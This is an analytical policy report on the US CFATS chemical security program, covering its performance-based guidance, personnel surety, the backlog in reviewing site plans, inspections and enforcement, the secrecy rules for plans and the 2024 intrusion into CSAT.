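DHS stated at the foot of every page of the guidance that the document created no legally enforceable requirements. A facility did not have to meet any of the metrics if DHS judged its other measures adequate. Meeting all of them did not guarantee approval either, since DHS wrote only that such a facility was "likely" to comply.

DHS wrote the guidance partly so that its staff would evaluate plans consistently. A few commenters on the draft feared that inspectors would turn it into a checklist, which would violate the ban on rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. They asked DHS to explain how inspectors would use it. DHS answered that inspectors would "naturally" draw on the guidance but would not treat it as a de facto checklist, and left the text unchanged.

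These comments date from late 2008, before any inspector could have used the final guidance, so they show only what companies feared would happen. The fear was reasonable. DHS released the final version as it notified Tier 1 facilities that they had 120 days to submit a security plan. A manager facing that deadline had good reason to copy the examples in a document that described what the reviewer generally expected. An original solution might be cheaper, but the manager would have to persuade DHS that it worked.

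Copying the examples was harder for facilities unlike the ones DHS had in mind. Several commenters thought the draft guidance suited large chemical manufacturers better than unstaffed sites, small urban sites or fuel depots that hundreds of trucks visit each day. DHS acknowledged that some examples would not fit everyone and offered to work with each part of the industry, but it did not write separate guidance for them. It also refused to accept compliance with another federal program as automatic proof that a facility met a CFATS standard.

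A GAO review of the program's cybersecurity work, published in May 2020, provides better evidence of what happened. By then, DHS staff were using an internal Cyber Inspection Handbook, which grouped facilities by how much they relied on networked systems to control or protect their listed chemicals. For each group, it listed measures that a facility should demonstrate to gain approval.

| Reliance on networked systems | Estimated share of facilities, February 2020 | Measures for approval |
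|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 76 percent | Security policies, access control, password management, physical protection of computers, incident reporting, training |
| Partial | 20 percent | All of the above, in stronger form for access and passwords, plus recurring audits, documentation of the systems and their weaknesses, and an incident response system |
| Significant | 4 percent | All of the above, plus network monitoring, limits on remote access where relevant, backup power, recovery plans, and attention to security throughout a system's life |

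The commenters were therefore partly right, because inspectors came to work from a list, at least for computer security. Facilities could still propose other measures, and DHS may have applied the list loosely. The list also differed from the published one. The 2009 guidance includes network monitoring among its example targets even at Tier 4, while the handbook includes it only for the 4 percent of facilities that relied most on networks, or about 130 sites.

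The handbook's grouping probably matched security measures to the actual danger better than the tiers did. A warehouse with a padlock and a paper ledger, for example, does not need constant network monitoring, whatever its tier. But owners who relied on the published guidance would have prepared for a somewhat different assessment from the one they received, and some may have bought more security than DHS would have asked for.

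### How the guidance went out of date

In 2009, DHS wrote that it was likely to update the guidance periodically as it learned from running the program. GAO found that DHS had not reviewed or revised the document in more than ten years. Officials agreed that a review could be useful, but the program had no documented process for doing one.

By 2020 parts of the guidance were out of date. The chapter on computers covers the risks of modems, floppy disks and personal digital assistants, while officials said cloud computing might warrant an update. The advice on standard 13 calls for more guards and barriers when the national threat level rises to orange or red, on a color scale that DHS retired in 2011.

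Attackers had also made progress. GAO described how attackers used deceptive emails in 2015 to enter the office networks of Ukrainian electricity companies, then reached the systems that controlled the power grid. In 2018 the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, reported that attackers had targeted a Middle Eastern company's industrial safety systems, the type a chemical plant relies on when its other safeguards fail.

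The 2009 guidance had partly anticipated both problems. It warned that connecting office and control networks exposed the control systems, and that a safety system on the same network might share its weaknesses. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020) described the cyber guidance as seven pages of broadly written overview, which may be why its general principles were still sound. Advice to give people no more access than they need will probably always be right, but it does not tell a plant engineer how to configure a particular system.

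DHS's comparisons suggest that the gaps were moderate. In 2014 it compared the cyber metrics with a new voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It found no significant gaps but identified possible improvements, such as protecting removable storage devices. A second comparison, in 2015, found several potential gaps, including a lack of advice on using lessons from past incidents when planning recovery. Five years later, DHS still had not revised the guidance.

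The outdated guidance seems to have hurt large companies least. Officials at three of the five industry associations GAO interviewed considered it a helpful baseline, and officials at two said that their larger members had moved on to newer standards that matched or exceeded it. Small companies had less money and expertise and were more likely to depend on what DHS had published. The old guidance therefore harmed them most, and they were also the least able to tell that it was out of date.

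Nathan Anderson, who directed the GAO review, told Chemistry World that with threats evolving there was "very little assurance that facilities are, in fact, secured". This is a fair criticism of DHS's ability to know whether facilities were secure, but it does not show that they were insecure. GAO found that inspectors did no penetration testing, in which a friendly expert tries to break in, so they had no direct evidence either way.

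Performance standards are supposed to remain useful over time because they leave companies free to adopt better measures. The wording of standard 8, "deter cyber sabotage," means the same now as it did in 2007, but the amount of security needed to achieve it changes. Suppose a plant's defenses would have stopped 95 of every 100 attempted intrusions in 2009, but only 70 by 2020 because attackers had improved. If the plant still follows its approved plan, an inspector who compares the site with that plan will find no violation, even though an attempted intrusion is six times as likely to succeed.

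A performance standard can look current long after the guidance on how to meet it has stopped being useful. An outdated prescriptive rule is easier to spot, because anyone can see when it requires obsolete equipment. In this program, the estimate of how much security was enough was in the guidance and in the judgment of DHS staff, and someone had to revise that estimate to notice the problem.

DHS could have kept the guidance current without changing the regulations, because the guidance was not binding. The original took about seven months to go from public draft to final version, including a month for comments, so a revision every few years seems manageable. But DHS had not made anyone responsible for revising it on a schedule.

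DHS accepted GAO's recommendation, and CISA adopted a directive that required quarterly updates, longer-term reviews of major guidance and immediate warnings to facilities about new weaknesses. GAO considered that recommendation implemented. It closed its five others, about inspectors' cyber training and staffing, in January 2025 because the program no longer had legal authority.

### Personnel surety

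Standard 12 left facilities less freedom than the others. It required four background checks, which DHS called personnel surety, on employees, contractors and unescorted visitors with access to restricted areas or critical assets. A facility had to verify each person's identity and legal right to work, check their criminal history, and use measures to identify people with terrorist ties.

A company could run the first three checks itself or hire a contractor to do so. It might trace a Social Security number, search court records where the person had lived, and complete Form I-9, the federal form on eligibility to work. DHS described the same overall result for every tier, with a small difference for existing staff. A Tier 1 facility would repeat the checks at regular intervals, while DHS suggested no repetition at Tier 4.

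Companies could not check for terrorist ties themselves, because the government's watchlist, the Terrorist Screening Database, is not public. Under the 2009 CISA guidance, a facility could send a person's details to DHS, which would compare them with the watchlist. If the person already held certain federal credentials, such as a port worker's card or a license endorsement for driving hazardous materials, DHS would not vet them again. The facility still had to send the person's name and credential details so that DHS could confirm the credential was valid. The facility could escort visitors who had neither DHS vetting nor one of these credentials.

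According to the Department of Homeland Security, one commenter asked how a plant could verify the background of every parcel-delivery driver. DHS replied that the standard concerned people with unescorted access to restricted areas, so a plant could escort drivers in those areas instead of screening every driver before entry. A commenter also wanted checks only on employees who could reach chemicals in storage, but DHS replied that chemicals could also be stolen during manufacturing.

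This flexibility suited employers better than workers. DHS declined to specify which criminal-record searches suited each tier, because readers might consider that prescriptive. It referred facilities to the list of disqualifying crimes for port workers and hazardous-materials drivers, but did not require them to use it. Employers decided what to do with the results, so two plants could reach opposite decisions about the same applicant with an old conviction and both satisfy the standard.

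A commenter complained that the rules did not protect employees from excessive checks. DHS considered this a matter for privacy and employment law. Several companies also objected that a draft passage on how companies might let workers contest a result went beyond the standard, and DHS deleted it. Anyone DHS linked to terrorism could still challenge the finding through the program's own appeals process.

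In 2009, DHS was still developing the system for watchlist checks, and it did not extend them to Tiers 3 and 4 until July 2019, four years before the program's authority expired. In early 2013, those two tiers contained 85 percent of the facilities with a final tier. So for most of the program's life, most covered facilities probably operated without the watchlist check, the only one of the four checks that specifically looked for terrorists.

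Companies could begin the other three checks as soon as they hired someone to run them, but the watchlist check had to wait for the government to build its part, so it is hard to blame this delay on flexible standards. A regulator that requires a result companies can't achieve without its help has to be ready before they are.

### The Expedited Approval Program

The 2014 act created an Expedited Approval Program for facilities in Tiers 3 and 4, which could get faster approval by adopting measures from a prescriptive list. Because the program was voluntary, it was a rough test of whether companies wanted flexibility as much as their representatives claimed, or would give up some of it for certainty and speed.

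Participation in the program had been limited, according to a June 2017 GAO report that Anderson (2019) cited in testimony to a Senate committee.

The result fits the comments on the 2008 draft, where only one commenter asked outright for more prescriptive guidance. It also suggests that the security manager in Mitch and colleagues' interviews who preferred detailed rules may not have been typical of the chemical industry.

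But a facility could have declined for reasons other than a preference for performance standards. By 2015 the program was eight years old, and an owner who had already written a plan had less to gain from a shortcut. Following a standard list may also have cost more than a plan that used the fences, guards and procedures already in place. And if a facility could keep operating while DHS reviewed its plan, faster approval may not have been worth buying new equipment for.

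A better test would have offered facilities both routes from the start, before they had spent anything on a plan, and included a list cheap enough for a small company to follow. The limited participation still shows that adding a prescriptive option late, and only for the lower tiers, did not draw many facilities away from the flexible standards.

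## Approving plans, inspecting sites and enforcing

Because facilities chose their own security measures, DHS had to read every plan and judge whether the measures were good enough. It finished its first review in the second half of 2012, almost six years after Congress created the program. It then completed nearly all of the reviews in about three years, under the same eighteen standards.

### From a plan to an inspection

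A facility with a final tier described its security to DHS either by filling in a site security plan on the program's website or by submitting an Alternative Security Program. The alternative was an existing program, such as one from an industry association, that DHS accepted as giving equal protection. Either way, the facility listed the measures it already had and those it promised to add.

The steps and times below come from GAO's 2013 review of the program and GAO's follow-up in 2015.

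| Step | What DHS had to decide | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Review on paper | Do the measures, taken together, appear to meet each standard? If so, DHS authorizes the plan | DHS estimated 6 months to reach approval at best, and up to 20 if the facility had to revise its plan |
| Authorization inspection | Does the site match the plan, and should DHS approve it? | Target of 90 days after authorization for Tiers 1 and 2, and 120 days for Tiers 3 and 4 |
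| Carrying out the plan | Nothing; the facility adds the measures it promised | Commonly 6 to 12 months after approval |
| Compliance inspection | Has the facility kept its promises, and do the measures work? | Inspectors had 25 business days to submit their report |

Reviewing plans on paper required the most judgment. Suppose the owner of the farm-supply depot proposed to fence the ammonia tank, watch it with cameras and rely on the county sheriff. A reviewer could easily confirm that the plan mentioned a fence and cameras, but would find it much harder to decide whether those measures would delay an attacker until a deputy arrived, and two competent reviewers might well disagree.

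Authorization meant only that DHS considered the plan good enough to justify a site visit. From July 2012 DHS also authorized plans with gaps. In one authorization letter, it left open whether the plan met the cyber standard and said that inspectors would gather the missing information on site. Every letter included a condition about background checks, because DHS had not yet worked out how to run the watchlist check. If inspectors found that the site differed from the plan, the facility edited the plan, and DHS headquarters reviewed the changes before approving it.

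Once DHS approved a plan, inspection and enforcement became easier. DHS officials told GAO in 2015 that they saw an approved plan as a contract with the facility. A promise to put a camera on the north gate by June is easier to check than a standard such as "deter insider sabotage". In effect, approval turned the flexible standards into a prescriptive rule for one facility, largely written by the facility itself. Inspectors who returned later still had to consider whether the measures worked and whether the site had changed, but they no longer had to decide how much security was enough. DHS had to decide that before approving the plan, and for years it could not do so quickly.

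### The 2011 memo

In July 2011 Penny Anderson became director of the Infrastructure Security Compliance Division, the DHS office that ran the program. Rand Beers, the under secretary above her, asked her to look at the program as an outsider would. That November she and her deputy sent him a memo on the division's problems, and in December someone leaked it to the press.

The most serious problem was that DHS had not approved any site security plans, carried out any compliance inspections, or designed a procedure for those inspections. Facilities had by then submitted about 4,200 plans. GAO, which examined the memo in 2012, put DHS's spending on the program at about $442 million for fiscal years 2007 to 2012.

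In *Beset by strife at chemical security office*, Fox News published much of what the director wrote about her staff. The division employed about 200 people, more than half of them in inspections and enforcement. It had hired many of the inspectors before properly defining their job. A number came from law enforcement and expected similar work, and some sought the right to carry a firearm although they had no police powers. Members of the training department lacked professional training. The division had also bought hazmat suits and rappelling ropes, which it had little use for because it did not respond to emergencies.

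She also complained about bargaining with the inspectors' union. The two sides had spent more than 16 weeks discussing whether inspectors should record their vehicle mileage daily instead of monthly, and she feared that talks over larger changes could delay the program by months or years.

The memo was one manager's assessment, based on a staff survey, her own observations and an internal DHS report. Beers told Congress that it was not a formal audit and that parts of it lacked context. Another official told GAO that its tone was too negative and that no sound evaluation supported its claims. These cautions are reasonable for the passages on morale and professionalism, which outsiders cannot easily check. But 11 of the 12 managers responsible for the corrective actions told GAO that the actions were needed, and the number of approved plans can be checked by counting them.

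Even that number caused some confusion. A senior DHS official told Fox News in December 2011 that the division had approved 38 plans since the memo. The official probably meant preliminary authorizations, because GAO later counted only 18 approvals by the end of 2012, all since July of that year. At a 2012 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a committee chairman complained that DHS had still not given any plan final approval.

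The director worried that DHS leaders and others in the administration believed the program was further along than it was. Senator Susan Collins, who had helped draft the founding legislation, was "extremely disappointed" by the findings, according to Fox News' *Senior Republican slams DHS for misleading Congress on chemical security office*. Beers denied that DHS had held back, saying it had told lawmakers about a number of problems at hearings and in private briefings. He admitted that DHS had originally meant to approve every high-risk facility's plan by the end of 2010. He now hoped to finish by the end of 2012, but said all his earlier targets had proved wrong.

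This one did too. In April 2013 GAO worked out how long DHS would need for some 3,120 plans that it had not begun to review. DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month:

3,120 ÷ 40 = 78 months, or 6.5 years

3,120 ÷ 30 = 104 months, or about 8.7 years

GAO rounded this to seven to nine years. The estimate left out about 900 facilities that did not yet have a final tier, and it left out revisiting approved plans once DHS had settled the watchlist check. GAO expected the whole system, including compliance inspections, to be operating in eight to ten years, which meant between 2021 and 2023. The program's authority expired in 2023.

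In 2012 the House Appropriations Committee called the lack of progress on CFATS unacceptable, in a report that Chemical Facility Security News (2012) quotes. The committee noted that under the Coast Guard's program, ships and port facilities had assessed their vulnerabilities and developed security plans within two years of the 2002 maritime security act. Chemical facilities had also written plans but were waiting for DHS to read them.

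### Why the reviews took so long

DHS had published guidance for facilities in 2009 but, according to GAO, had not developed any for its own reviewers. Without guidance, the reviewers treated the eighteen standards as prescriptive criteria and checked each plan against them one by one, instead of asking whether the plan's measures worked together. The director considered this contrary to the intent of the founding law, and the ban on requiring particular measures was meant to prevent such rigid reviews.

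After October 2011, DHS told reviewers to consider how a facility's layers of security met the purpose of each standard. This was closer to the law, but the new process was slow for a different reason. Specialists reviewed each plan one after another, and then a single person checked every plan for quality. Even at four plans every working day, that person would have needed about four years to check 4,000 plans. Reviewers also read a plan to the end before returning it, even if they had found a serious gap on the first page.

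Both faults were managerial, and a regulator with prescriptive rules could have made the same mistakes. But performance standards also slowed each review. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2016) described the normal route to approval as negotiating a plan with DHS. If a rule requires an eight-foot fence, a reviewer can apply the same height check at every plant. Under CFATS, a fence that was good enough for a plant five minutes from a police station might be inadequate for one thirty minutes away, so a decision about one plant did little to settle the next.

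The reviewer also could not simply tell the facility what to add. If the plan was too weak, DHS explained the weakness, the facility proposed something else, and DHS then had to assess the new proposal. The gap between DHS's estimates of six and 20 months suggests how much time these exchanges took.

The widely varying quality of facilities' plans also slowed approvals. Some of the variation was probably due to carelessness, but an owner who has to show "sufficient" delay of an attack, and has seen no approved plan from a similar site, can only guess how much detail the reviewer wants. DHS lacked dedicated staff with the skills to help such facilities improve their plans.

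Beers and the director both partly blamed haste. The director said that early pressure to move at "an impractical pace", without a developed plan, had led DHS to hire people and spend money before it knew what the program required. Congress had given DHS only six months to write the rule. DHS probably lost more time by rushing than it would have spent training reviewers first.

### How DHS cleared the queue

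By July 2014 the program seemed to be working better, though still slowly. C&EN reported that DHS had approved more than 800 plans in the previous 18 months, or about 44 a month. The program covered more than 4,000 facilities, so about 3,200 remained, which would have taken another six years at that rate. But C&EN reported that the reviews and compliance inspections were expected to take "at least another three years", so whoever made that forecast must have assumed that DHS would speed up considerably.

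DHS approved plans faster as 2014 went on. The Congressional Research Service (2014) reported a total of 506 approvals in a February report and 819 in *Chemical Facility Security* (2014), published just under five months later, an increase of more than 60 a month. GAO found that DHS averaged 85 approvals a month over 2014 and 90 a month in the second half.

| Date of the estimate | Plans approved | Plans a month | Plans remaining | Time to finish |
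|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 (GAO) | 18 | 30 to 40 expected | 3,120 | 7 to 9 years |
| July 2014 (from C&EN's figures) | More than 800 | 44 | About 3,200 | About 6 years |
| April 2015 (GAO) | 1,727 | 80 to 100 | 929 | 9 to 12 months |

The three figures for remaining plans cover slightly different groups. GAO's figure for 2015, for example, leaves out 270 plans already under review and 461 facilities without a final tier. Including these, about 1,660 facilities still had no approved plan in April 2015, roughly 1,500 fewer than C&EN's figures imply for the previous July. DHS approved about 900 plans in between. Most of the other 600 facilities had presumably left the program, for instance because they no longer held enough of a listed chemical. So the queue shrank partly because DHS worked faster and partly because it had fewer plans to review.

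GAO later told Congress that DHS had eliminated the backlog. If DHS kept up its 2014 pace, it would have finished in early 2016, at least four years sooner than GAO had projected in 2013.

DHS officials told GAO that several changes explained the improvement. From July 2012, teams of specialists reviewed each plan at the same time instead of one after another, and returned deficient plans immediately. DHS gave reviewers and inspectors written guidance and lessons from earlier approvals. It introduced a new case-tracking system in December 2013 and a simpler website for facilities in March 2014. It called facilities before inspections to help them prepare, sent smaller teams, and let inspectors help facility staff edit the plan during the visit. If a company owned several covered sites with the same security procedures, DHS reused the documents from one inspection at the next. The Expedited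 Approval Program, which Congress had created to reduce the backlog, contributed almost nothing, since only one facility had used it by June 2016.

Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because DHS had kept no data on how long reviews took under the old process. The order of the work may also have helped, because DHS aimed to finish Tier 1 before Tier 2. The later plans therefore came mostly from lower-risk facilities, which needed less security and may have been easier to judge.

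The recovery suggests that performance standards were not the main cause of the delay, because the eighteen standards stayed the same while approvals rose from none to about 90 a month. But several of the changes worked by making plans more alike. Internal guidance gave reviewers a common idea of what was adequate, and reused company documents and industry programs let one negotiation cover many sites. A regulator with flexible standards can apparently review thousands of plans in a few years if it first finds ways to avoid treating each one as entirely new.

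### What inspectors found

DHS began compliance inspections in September 2013. By April 2015 it had inspected 83 of the 1,727 facilities with approved plans, or about four a month. Inspecting all of the roughly 2,900 facilities then in the program every two years would have required about 120 inspections a month. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility* (2014) had predicted that, at the rates of that time, DHS would have to start reinspecting its earliest approved facilities before it had approved the last of the original group. Inspectors working through the backlog of plans were unavailable to check whether facilities were carrying out the plans DHS had already approved.

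GAO examined the 69 inspections for which DHS had complete reports in February 2015. At 34 of the facilities, or 49 percent, inspectors found that the owner had missed the deadline for at least one promised measure. Those facilities needed another three weeks to a year to finish.

This is a poor result for a program in its eighth year, but half the sites were not necessarily insecure. A facility counted as noncompliant if it had missed a single measure, and owners who had promised more improvements had more chances to miss a deadline. A plant running late on an ambitious plan may have been better protected than one on time with a modest plan. But DHS officials agreed that a facility remained vulnerable until it installed what it had promised. The first inspections may also have been mostly of facilities in the highest tiers, because DHS had planned to approve their plans first.

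GAO was more critical of DHS's follow-up. Inspectors recommended a second visit to 13 of the 34 facilities, and neither a second visit nor enforcement action for the other 21. DHS had no written procedure for how much extra time to allow, when to return or how to track the facilities that were behind. Officials replied that they decided case by case and kept each inspection report open until the facility had fixed the problem. Different deadlines may have been justified, since building a perimeter wall takes longer than updating software. But without written rules, neither GAO nor an owner given three weeks could tell whether a competitor had been given a year for the same failure.

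DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to document its procedures. Three years later, GAO reported that DHS had made substantial progress in completing compliance inspections.

In GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*, CISA officials described typical problems from the program's inspections. These included incomplete or unmonitored intrusion detection systems, incomplete controls over improperly labeled chemicals, and missing background checks. Inspectors had some of these corrected on the spot. An unmonitored alarm would look fine in a written plan, which is a good argument for visiting sites.

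### Orders, fines and closure

DHS had to take several steps before it could punish a facility. It first had to notify the owner in writing of what was wrong, offer a consultation and set a deadline. If the problem wasn't fixed by then, DHS could order the facility to act by a certain date. If the facility violated that order, DHS could issue a second one that fined it up to $25,000 a day, closed it, or both.

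At the maximum rate, a facility that defied an order would owe $525,000 after three weeks and about $9.1 million after a year. Those are serious sums for most owners, but a facility could be fined only for defying an order, not for missing a deadline in its security plan. An owner could therefore postpone building a $1 million barrier until an inspector noticed and the facility received a formal order, and still avoid any fine by building it before the order's deadline.

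| Step | Times used, from the start of compliance inspections to May 2015 |
|---|---|
| Extra time to comply, without an order | 34, among the 69 inspections GAO analyzed |
| Order to correct a violation of the plan | None |
| Fine | None |
| Closure | None |

Inspectors recommended enforcement against only one of the 34 late facilities, and headquarters decided to work with that facility instead. According to GAO's *Chemical Security 20 Years After the Oklahoma City Bombing* (2015), officials said that none of the violations was serious enough for a fine and that they had found working with facilities individually more productive than formal action.

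It is hard to tell how often DHS used its powers after that. CISA counted enforcement actions in categories such as warnings, but when GAO asked for the program's data for its 2026 report, CISA no longer had them in a readily accessible form.

The lenient approach made sense in the first years. Most of the 34 facilities were probably going through their first compliance inspection, and DHS, which had kept facilities waiting for years, was poorly placed to fine them for being a few weeks late. Closing a plant can also harm its customers and workers, so the threat of closure is credible only in extreme cases. But if DHS always grants more time, owners will eventually learn this, and those with limited budgets will put security behind any obligation that carries a real penalty. A small automatic fine for each missed deadline might have worked better than a large one that DHS never expected to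 impose, although the statute did not provide for automatic fines.

### Inspectors as advisers

DHS inspectors also advised facilities. By February 2012, before DHS had approved any plans, they had made 925 "compliance assistance visits" to help facilities understand the rules and prepare their plans. Under the revised process, if a plan was deficient, inspectors made another such visit to explain the problem and present options for fixing it.

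The advice was useful because a conversation at the site can settle in an afternoon what might otherwise take months of letters. DHS officials considered these visits one of the main ways the new process saved time. GAO contacted 15 trade associations for its 2013 report, and the 11 that replied had mixed views on how effective DHS's outreach was.

The value of an inspection also depended on what the inspector knew. In a later review, GAO found that DHS had not included cybersecurity skills in its planning for the inspector workforce. DHS also had not considered how heavily facilities relied on computer systems when it estimated how many staff it needed. An inspector who understands fences better than networks may steer a facility toward spending its money on fences.

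Letting the same people advise and inspect creates a conflict of interest. An inspector who suggested an alarm system is likely to be reluctant to report later that it is inadequate. The conflict was greatest at the authorization inspection, where inspectors could help edit the plan and then advise headquarters on whether to approve it. Headquarters staff reviewed any changes before approval, but they had not seen the site and depended on the inspector's description.

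The danger was smaller at compliance inspections, because inspectors mainly had to check whether the facility had installed what it promised, and they could report honestly on that without admitting to bad advice. The early results fit this. Inspectors reported missed deadlines at half the sites, which they probably would not have done if they had been protecting the owners. They almost never recommended enforcement, but this may reflect headquarters policy as much as closeness to the facilities.

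Inspectors' advice could also weaken the rule against requiring particular measures. DHS could not order a facility to build a concrete barrier, but an inspector could mention that barriers had satisfied reviewers elsewhere. The owner could ignore the hint, though few would have wanted to when a plan that needed revision could face up to 20 months of review. Following the advice saved time and may have improved security if the inspector was right. But DHS could have been setting its real requirements in conversations that no other facility heard and no court could review.

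A regulator can reduce these problems by sending different inspectors to advise a facility and to check it, and by publishing its most common advice without naming the sites. Using separate inspectors requires enough trained people in each region, which DHS did not have in 2011. Publishing advice would have been difficult under CFATS because the program's rules restricted who could see the details of a facility's security.

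## Protecting the security plans held by the regulator

DHS had to collect thousands of security plans in order to approve them. Facilities submitted their plans through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), the online system they also used to file Top-Screens and vulnerability assessments. CSAT held details of the defenses at the country's high-risk chemical sites, including the types of fence, lock and alarm. It also held details of their weaknesses, in the assessments and in the lists of measures that owners had promised but not yet installed. An attacker who copied all of this could choose the least protected site without visiting any.

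According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, a commission that President Clinton established in 1996, long before CFATS, found that owners of critical infrastructure were reluctant to share confidential business information with the government. One proposed remedy was to exempt the information from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. CFATS required high-risk chemical facilities to file with DHS, but a manager who expects outsiders to read an assessment has good reason to describe the facility's weaknesses vaguely.

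### Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information

Congress required DHS to keep the program's security records from the public, with protections consistent with those for similar maritime security information (U.S. Code, 2023). DHS created a category for these records, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI). *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies the category to vulnerability assessments, security plans, DHS's letters about them, inspection documents and the sensitive parts of enforcement orders. The category also covers Top-Screens and DHS's decisions about which facilities were high-risk.

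The category protected documents more than the facts in them. DHS explained the distinction in its manual *Safeguarding Information Designated as Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2008). A Top-Screen reporting the farm-supply depot's 6,000 pounds of fertilizer would have been CVI, but a stock ledger showing the same amount would not. The category also excluded records that a facility produced under other laws, such as the declarations that some plants make to international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so companies could not use CFATS to withhold information they already owed to someone else.

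To see CVI, a person had to be an Authorized User and have a "need to know". Becoming an Authorized User took little more than an online training course. DHS could also demand background checks and nondisclosure agreements, but in 2008 it required neither. The need to know was the stricter test. People met it if they needed a specific document to carry out, supervise or train for security work that DHS had approved or directed. Those who gave them legal advice also met it, as did federal employees whose duties required the information.

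The local DHS inspector decided whether a police chief or county emergency manager qualified to see a facility's security plan. The facility and the official then agreed on which pages the official needed and whether the official would receive a copy or read them at the site.

Anyone holding CVI had to mark every page, lock the material away when unattended and destroy it when no longer needed. These precautions were fairly modest. The manual recommended encrypted email but also allowed password-protected attachments, and ordinary fax machines if someone was waiting to receive the fax.

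The rules were stricter about public access. DHS did not release CVI under the Freedom of Information Act, although it could remove the protected parts of a document and release the rest. State and local officials could not release CVI under their own public-records laws either.

If DHS took a facility to court, the Secretary decided who could see the protected material. The government could ask the judge for permission to black out passages or replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. The judge read the originals in private and had to agree to the request on finding that the defendant could still prepare a defense. In lawsuits unrelated to enforcing CFATS, nobody could obtain CVI without the Secretary's consent. Neighbors suing a plant after an explosion, for instance, would normally have had to argue their case without its security plan.

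Anyone who improperly disclosed Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), including a local official, could face a civil penalty or an order to retrieve the document. Federal employees could also face discipline.

### What the secrecy cost

Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge the program. Residents could not learn from DHS whether a nearby plant was high-risk, let alone whether its security was adequate. Other laws gave them some information about the plant's chemicals, but not about its guards and alarms. Secrecy also kept owners from learning from each other, because an owner writing a first plan would ordinarily have had no need to know what DHS had approved for a competitor.

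DHS could have eased the second problem without exposing any site, because the manual allowed it to use CVI in public advisories if it removed any details that identified a facility or revealed its weaknesses.

Protecting the plans may have harmed emergency responders most. Twelve of the 15 people killed in the explosion at West, Texas, were first responders, according to GAO. Afterward, the President ordered agencies to share more information about chemical sites with local officials, and in the 2014 act Congress told DHS to help prepare responders. But the U.S. Code (2014) required DHS to give state and local officials such information "as the Secretary determines appropriate", so a particular fire department was not guaranteed to receive anything.

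### Whether responders had what they needed

In 2018 GAO examined how much of this information reached local responders. Most responders relied instead on the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. That law created local emergency planning committees, which include firefighters, officials, health workers and plant owners, and required facilities to send the committees inventories of hazardous chemicals. GAO compared the two laws' chemical lists and found that more than 200 CFATS chemicals might be missing from these inventories, depending on each state's rules. From a random sample, it estimated that about 32 percent of high-risk facilities had at least one of those chemicals.

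A missing entry can be dangerous. Aluminum powder, one of the chemicals GAO identified, gives off flammable gas when it touches water. A crew that does not know it is there may spray it with water when they should use sand or a dry chemical.

DHS had built an online portal, the Infrastructure Protection Gateway, where approved officials could look up each high-risk facility's name, location, tier and chemicals. Few local officials used it. The country had more than 3,000 planning committees, but only 14 local accounts could see the names and quantities of chemicals at CFATS facilities. GAO interviewed 15 committees whose areas contained 373 high-risk facilities.

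| What officials told GAO | Committees, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Did not know which local facilities CFATS covered | 11 |
| Had no access to CFATS information in the portal | 13 |
| Had not heard of the portal | 7 |

GAO did not choose these committees at random, so the figures do not show how common the problem was nationwide. But it picked counties with many high-risk facilities, where one would expect officials to know the program best.

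Secrecy was only part of the cause, since almost half the committees had never heard of the portal and so had not been refused access. Since 2008, DHS had also advised facilities to give responders a version of their information with the CVI removed, and it let facilities disclose CVI in an emergency without the usual checks. Inspectors checked that facilities had contacted the local police and fire departments. At one inspection GAO attended, the inspectors questioned both departments to confirm that they had the facility's emergency plan. Some responders therefore probably knew the important facts without using the portal.

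Still, the rules made sharing awkward. A planning committee could circulate a protected list only among members who had the training and a need to know, and some members ran other local plants. The emergency exception was also of limited use, because a fire crew needs to know about aluminum powder before it arrives, and the manager who could tell them may be at home asleep. DHS might have avoided much of this by putting the names and quantities of chemicals in a less restricted category than the positions of cameras and alarms. Responders need the chemical list to work safely, although it would also be useful to a thief.

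DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to promote the portal. In a reply quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2018), it added that it could not require first responders to use the portal or to accept facilities' invitations to visit. It promised that by the end of March 2019 it would contact the committees responsible for the top 25 percent of high-risk facilities. GAO answered that responders near the other 75 percent also needed the information.

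By September 2020 DHS had done much more than it promised, contacting committees or their representatives in 937 counties, which contained 70.1 percent of high-risk facilities. It also reported many new portal users, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. But the new users were state and federal employees, whereas GAO had found the shortage among local ones. Contacting a committee also does not guarantee that anyone on it can look up a chemical outside working hours.

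### The intrusion of January 2024

An intruder had access to part of CSAT from January 23 to 26, 2024. CISA's legal authority to run CFATS had expired six months earlier, but the records were still in the system.

CISA's online notice, *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, reports that the agency detected suspicious activity on January 26 on a commercial network device that served CSAT, took the system offline and began an investigation. The investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond that device or copied any data. CISA added that the data were encrypted, that the intruder's type of access did not reach the encryption keys, and that each CSAT application had its own security controls.

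This is reassuring, but CISA did not claim to have proved that nobody read the files. It listed these records as potentially exposed:

| Type of record | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Top-Screens | The facility's address, its chemicals and how it stored them |
| Vulnerability assessments | Physical and cyber defenses and their locations |
| Site security plans | Barriers, alarms and computer controls, and how the facility had dealt with its weaknesses |
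| Personnel surety submissions | Names, dates of birth, and citizenship or gender; sometimes passport numbers |
| CSAT user accounts | Login details for people who used the system |

Even without evidence of theft, this was a "major incident" under federal information security law because of the number of people and organizations potentially affected.

The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* says its publisher broke the story of the intrusion in March, when CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline. Vumetric's *Chemical facilities warned of possible data theft in CISA CSAT breach* (2024) says The Record's sources identified the second system as the Infrastructure Protection Gateway, though CISA would not give details. If the sources were right, the intrusion also affected the portal DHS had been urging responders to use.

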